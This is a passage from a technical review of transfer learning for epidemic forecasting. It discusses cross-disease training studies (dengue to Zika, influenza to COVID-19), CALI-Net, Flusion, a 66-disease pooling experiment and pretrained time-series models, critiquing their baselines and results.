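Roster and colleagues tested most of these methods on weekly records from Brazilian cities. They trained on dengue in 4,587 cities to forecast Zika in 1,527, and on laboratory-confirmed severe influenza in 217 cities to forecast COVID-19 in 2,795. They forecast two to nine weeks ahead. To simulate different stages of an outbreak, they let the adapted models use data on the target disease up to one of three cutoff dates, set four weeks apart.

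For Zika, the random forest with TrAdaBoost was the most accurate. A forest trained only on dengue had nearly the same median error up to five weeks ahead and was slightly worse after that. For COVID-19, the fine-tuned network did best. At the latest cutoff, it beat models trained only on COVID-19 at horizons up to eight weeks. Even the network trained only on influenza beat the one trained only on COVID-19 at most horizons at that cutoff.

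Roster and colleagues call the models trained only on the target disease an "aspirational baseline", because each one learned from the full epidemic in half the cities and then forecast the same period in the other half. No forecaster could have had such a model early in an outbreak, so beating it is impressive. But the study omits two alternatives that a forecaster would have had, a model fitted to the few weeks of Zika or COVID-19 data available at the cutoff and a forecast that repeats the latest count. The size of the practical gain from using dengue or influenza data is therefore unknown. The dengue records also run from 2014 to 2020, so unless Roster and colleagues cut them off at each forecast date, the Zika models learned partly from later dengue epidemics.

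They also simulated diseases, and the results show when transfer fails. The source disease had a transmission rate of 0.191 and a recovery rate of 0.05 per time step, and they varied both rates to create nine target diseases. The network trained on the source disease beat the models trained only on the target disease at every forecast horizon when the target had a transmission rate of 0.25 and a recovery rate of 0.01. The target-only models did better when those rates were 0.35 and 0.15.

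The early growth rate doesn't explain this result. In the simulated equations, an epidemic first grows at roughly the transmission rate minus the recovery and death rates. This is 0.11 for the source, 0.21 for the disease where transfer worked and 0.17 for the one where it failed, so the failure came with the growth rate closer to the source's. Correlation with the source was highest for the disease where transfer worked and near zero for the one where it failed, and Roster and colleagues suggest correlation as a simple guide to choosing a source. However, a forecaster facing a new disease has only a few weeks of data, and two rising curves will correlate whatever happens afterwards.

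### An influenza model in the spring of 2020

In *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic*, Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues (2020) forecast influenza-like illness (ILI) after COVID-19 patients had begun to enter the count. Models trained on earlier seasons predicted the usual spring decline. The paper's system, CALI-Net, combines an older influenza network, EpiDeep, trained on ILI since 2004, with a new network that takes 15 COVID-19 signals as input, including confirmed cases, emergency visits, thermometer readings and health-related tweets.

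CALI-Net has an explicit guard against negative transfer. During training, a penalty pulls the new network's forecasts towards EpiDeep's, and the strength of the pull on each past week is

1 − (EpiDeep's squared error that week) ÷ (range of EpiDeep's squared errors)

In weeks that EpiDeep forecast well, the value is near 1 and the new network imitates EpiDeep. In EpiDeep's worst weeks, the value is about zero, so the network learns from the COVID-19 signals instead.

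The test covered weeks 9 to 15 of 2020 in ten US regions and the country as a whole. CALI-Net beat EpiDeep in all 11 areas during weeks 9 to 11, when an unusual rise broke the old seasonal pattern, and in six areas during the decline that followed. The adaptation therefore helped most during the unusual rise. Over all seven weeks, CALI-Net was the best model in five areas, and Delta Density, a statistical model that used only past ILI, was the best in another five.

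EpiDeep had no COVID-19 data, so those wins reflect both the new signals and the transfer design. Comparing CALI-Net with networks that used the same COVID-19 signals but no transfer is a better test of what the old influenza seasons added. Nationally, in weeks 12 to 15, those networks forecast flat or rising ILI, while CALI-Net followed the decline. The guard improved forecasts one week ahead but seemed to worsen them at longer horizons. Rodríguez and colleagues collected their data in May 2020, after the test weeks, so the signals may include corrections that were not available at the time.

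### More data on the same disease

Much of the recent enthusiasm for pooling comes from influenza models that were not deliberately trained on any other disease. Flusion forecast hospital admissions reported through a system that had recorded only one ordinary influenza season, so its developers added two series with much longer histories: laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions at selected hospitals, and ILI+, which multiplies the ILI percentage by the share of laboratory tests positive for influenza. They left out the 2009 pandemic and the two seasons that COVID-19 restrictions suppressed. To forecast a state's admissions, Flusion's trees use only that state's own admissions as input on current influenza activity.

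The developers then refitted the main boosted-tree model with less training data and scored all versions on the 2023–24 season.

| Training data | Relative WIS (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Three influenza series, all places together | 0.625 |
| Three influenza series, each place separately | 0.780 |
| Hospital admissions only, all places together | 0.857 |

Adding the two other influenza series cut the error by 27%, and training on all places together cut it by 20%. A model missing either feature would have done worse than the CDC's combined forecast, which scored 0.731. This is a proper ablation, but it covers only one season.

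ILI+ is meant to remove patients with RSV, COVID-19 and other infections from the ILI data. In another experiment, the developers skipped that correction, along with an adjustment for changes in hospital testing, and the score improved slightly, to 0.600. Including patients with other viruses in the training data did not worsen the influenza forecasts, at least in that winter.

Beesley and colleagues describe another influenza model, which used the longer ILI record to reconstruct past hospital admissions and then trained on the reconstruction. It placed fourth in the CDC's challenge in 2022–23 and second the next year. These results are strong evidence for pooling several measures of one disease, but they don't show whether measles or dengue data would also help.

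### Sixty-six diseases

Beesley and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the largest test of that question. They assembled weekly records of 66 diseases, or 76 counting subtypes such as influenza A and B, from 13 public sources. The collection has more than two million weekly counts of at least one case, some from the late 1800s. They define a data stream as one disease from one source, so US influenza admissions and the World Health Organization's influenza counts are separate streams.

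For each of 20 target streams they trained the same model on four sets of data, each broader than the last:

1. the target stream alone
2. every stream for the same disease
3. every disease that spreads the same way, in one of four groups (respiratory, sexual, fecal-oral or vector-borne, which means carried by insects or ticks)
4. all 66 diseases, with half the rows dropped at random to keep the size manageable

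The test used three kinds of model: boosted trees given prepared features such as recent trend and noise level, an LSTM given the last 52 weeks that forecast recursively, and the nearest-match method. It covered forecasts one to four weeks ahead between 2010 and 2024, on up to 2,926 separate time series, and produced about 21 million forecasts.

Training on the target stream alone gave the lowest MAE in only 15.1% of cases, where a case is one time series forecast with one kind of model. Beesley and colleagues report this as an improvement from other data in 84.9% of cases, which overstates the benefit. If all four training sets were equally good, at least one of the other three would still give a lower MAE than the target stream alone 75% of the time, so the head-to-head comparisons are more informative.

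| Training data | Beat the single stream, all three models | Beat it, trees and LSTM only |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease | 61% | 66% |
| Same transmission | 78% | 84% |
| All diseases | 72% | 81% |

By these figures, adding diseases that spread the same way helped more often than adding other data on the same disease, and adding everything else helped slightly less often.

COVID-19 complicates this reading because it accounts for more than half of the forecast series. Almost all the COVID-19 data came from one source, so the same-disease set added little, and the same-transmission set was the first to bring in much new data. Errors for COVID-19 then fell noticeably in all three models. The overall 78% could therefore come largely from one pandemic recorded in many places at once. For example, if COVID-19 made up 55% of the comparisons and the same-transmission set did best in 95% of those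 (both figures are hypothetical), it would have done best in only about 57% of the rest.

A model trained only on COVID-19's own history was also bound to forecast poorly early in the pandemic. Beesley and colleagues retrained the trees and the LSTM once a year, so throughout 2021 the COVID-19-only versions were trained only on data from 2020. A forecaster would probably retrain more often, which might have narrowed the gap. The nearest-match method, whose library grew every week, gained less from other diseases. Beesley and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a few recent weeks, but its weekly updates may also have left less room for improvement.

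For diseases other than COVID-19 and dengue, the trees and the LSTM improved somewhat with each expansion of the training set, up to the same-transmission set. The nearest-match method did not clearly benefit from other diseases, and using all 66 was no better than using the same-transmission set, and sometimes worse.

The two kinds of gain are easiest to separate for US influenza admissions. Adding other influenza streams reduced the error considerably in all three models, as it did for Flusion, and adding other respiratory diseases reduced it further in all three. This second reduction is the study's best evidence that another disease's history can help even after a forecaster has used everything available on the target disease. Forecasts for the two larger influenza streams, from the World Health Organization and the US laboratory network, improved little because those streams already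 had long records. Across the 20 streams, the largest gains tended to come where the target had the least data, as the inequality for pooled weights implies.

All these comparisons are between versions of the same model. Beesley and colleagues left the LSTM's settings at their software defaults, and an LSTM fitted to one short series will overfit badly. Pooling may partly correct this overfitting, which a regression with three lags would have avoided. The study measures how much other diseases improve each model, but judging whether the improved model is worth using would require comparing it with a simple regression on the disease's own history over the same dates.

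### Which diseases the matches came from

The nearest-match method records where each match came from, so Beesley and colleagues could count which diseases contributed to the COVID-19 forecasts. Influenza supplied the most matches. Respiratory diseases together supplied 75% of matches but made up 63% of the library, so they were chosen only about 1.2 times as often as their share of the library would imply.

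COVID-19's own past was far more useful. The method chose stretches of COVID-19 data at more than four times their share of the library, although it wasn't told which disease each stretch came from. Scarlet fever came next, ahead of influenza after adjusting for the amount of influenza data in the library. In the forecasts of total US cases, COVID-19's share of the matches grew during the pandemic as its record lengthened, but influenza remained a major contributor to the end.

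### Why dengue forecasts got worse

Dengue is the main case of negative transfer in the study. Models trained on all vector-borne diseases made worse dengue forecasts than models trained on dengue alone. The difference was small for the boosted trees and substantial for the LSTM and the nearest-match method.

Beesley and colleagues attribute this to noise in the added vector-borne series, which fluctuated far more over short periods, relative to their average, than the dengue series did. Dividing by the latest count makes a jump from 2 cases to 6 in one of those series look like a dengue epidemic tripling in a week. The trees had an input that measured recent noise, so they could learn to treat such series differently. The LSTM and the nearest-match method had no direct measure of it.

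Training on all 66 diseases mostly reversed the loss of accuracy, even though that set also included vector-borne diseases. The trees and the nearest-match method were again about as accurate as with dengue data alone, and the LSTM was clearly more accurate than with dengue data alone. The noisy series were probably a small share of the larger set, so they had less influence on the fit.

This result is evidence against choosing source diseases by biology. Dengue and the diseases in its group share a route of transmission, and some share a mosquito, yet their records were poor training data. In Brazil, however, dengue was a good source for Zika. Roster and colleagues used a long record to forecast a new disease, while Beesley and colleagues added other records to one that was already long. The inequality above favours the first kind of transfer. It also suggests that forecasters should compare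 noise levels and typical outbreak sizes before pooling, and give the model an input that describes them.

### Pretrained time-series models

The foundation models described earlier pool the most data, because developers pretrain them on as many series as they can find. *PEMS* (2023), an early example for epidemics, learned from the records of several diseases and then adapted to diseases outside its training data, including COVID-19.

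More recent epidemic models train largely on simulations, because real outbreaks are too few. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a model that trained on roughly a billion simulated time steps and then on seven real diseases, and forecast 17 diseases without refitting. *Reservoir* (2026) is the set of simulated outbreaks used as the only training data for Mantis, a forecasting model. Public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis, but that is not evidence of its accuracy. Simulations also have limits as training data. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, models trained on a mixture of real and simulated epidemics beat models trained on either kind alone.

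The other route is a general model pretrained on data such as sales, traffic and energy use. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* tests whether the content of the pretraining data matters. It pretrains each of two transformers, PatchTST and iTransformer, on different datasets, refits them to about twenty years of influenza-like illness data from ten US regions, and forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the four horizons.

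| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| US influenza admissions | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4, about 100,000 series from many fields | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Road traffic in California | 0.422 | 0.465 |

Influenza admissions were the best pretraining source for both models, again a gain from the same disease. COVID-19 deaths, the only data on a different disease, lowered PatchTST's error by 5% and raised iTransformer's by 4%. Road traffic data did nearly as well as COVID-19 data for PatchTST and better for iTransformer, so little of the benefit can come from anything specific to epidemics. Refitting PatchTST every 10 weeks instead of every 200 lowered its error to 0.422, as much as pretraining on traffic did.

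The paper also compares pretraining on a second series with using that series as an input, in a test on the last six months of data. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, trained on only three years of ILI, had an error of 0.583. Adding influenza admissions as an input reduced the error to 0.486, while training on twenty years of ILI without any admissions data reduced it to 0.428. Pretraining on admissions as well reduced it to 0.346. A mixture of several pretrained models had an error of 0.225 when pretrained on admissions, and 0.214, or 5% lower, when it also used admissions as an input. In this test, at least, a longer record of the target reduced error more than adding a second series as an input, and the second series helped mostly through training.

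Two 2026 comparisons got different results for general forecasting models used without refitting. In the influenza-like illness (ILI) test, the best version of Chronos had an average error of 0.683, much higher than that of a PatchTST model trained on ILI alone. But Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos, was one of the two best models on the 40 epidemic datasets that Panja and colleagues assembled.

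The amount of history available for each target probably explains much of this. Each ILI region had about 1,000 weeks of data, enough to train a network from scratch, whereas some of the 40 datasets had fewer than 100 time points. Panja and colleagues also left the competing models at default settings and gave them only the last 24 observations as inputs, so a weekly model's inputs did not reach back to the previous season. The pretrained models' advantage was least consistent where series were short and full of zeros, and simpler models did better on vector-borne diseases. *EpiGuard* (2026), a forecasting system tested on surveillance data from China and the United States, also found that no pretrained model was best everywhere, so it chooses among several for each task.

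Another weakness of backtesting pretrained models is that their training data may include public epidemic records from the weeks used as a test. Carefully replaying the forecast dates can't remove what a model has already learned. The safest evidence comes from forecast dates after training ended, and for models released in 2025 those dates cover about one winter.
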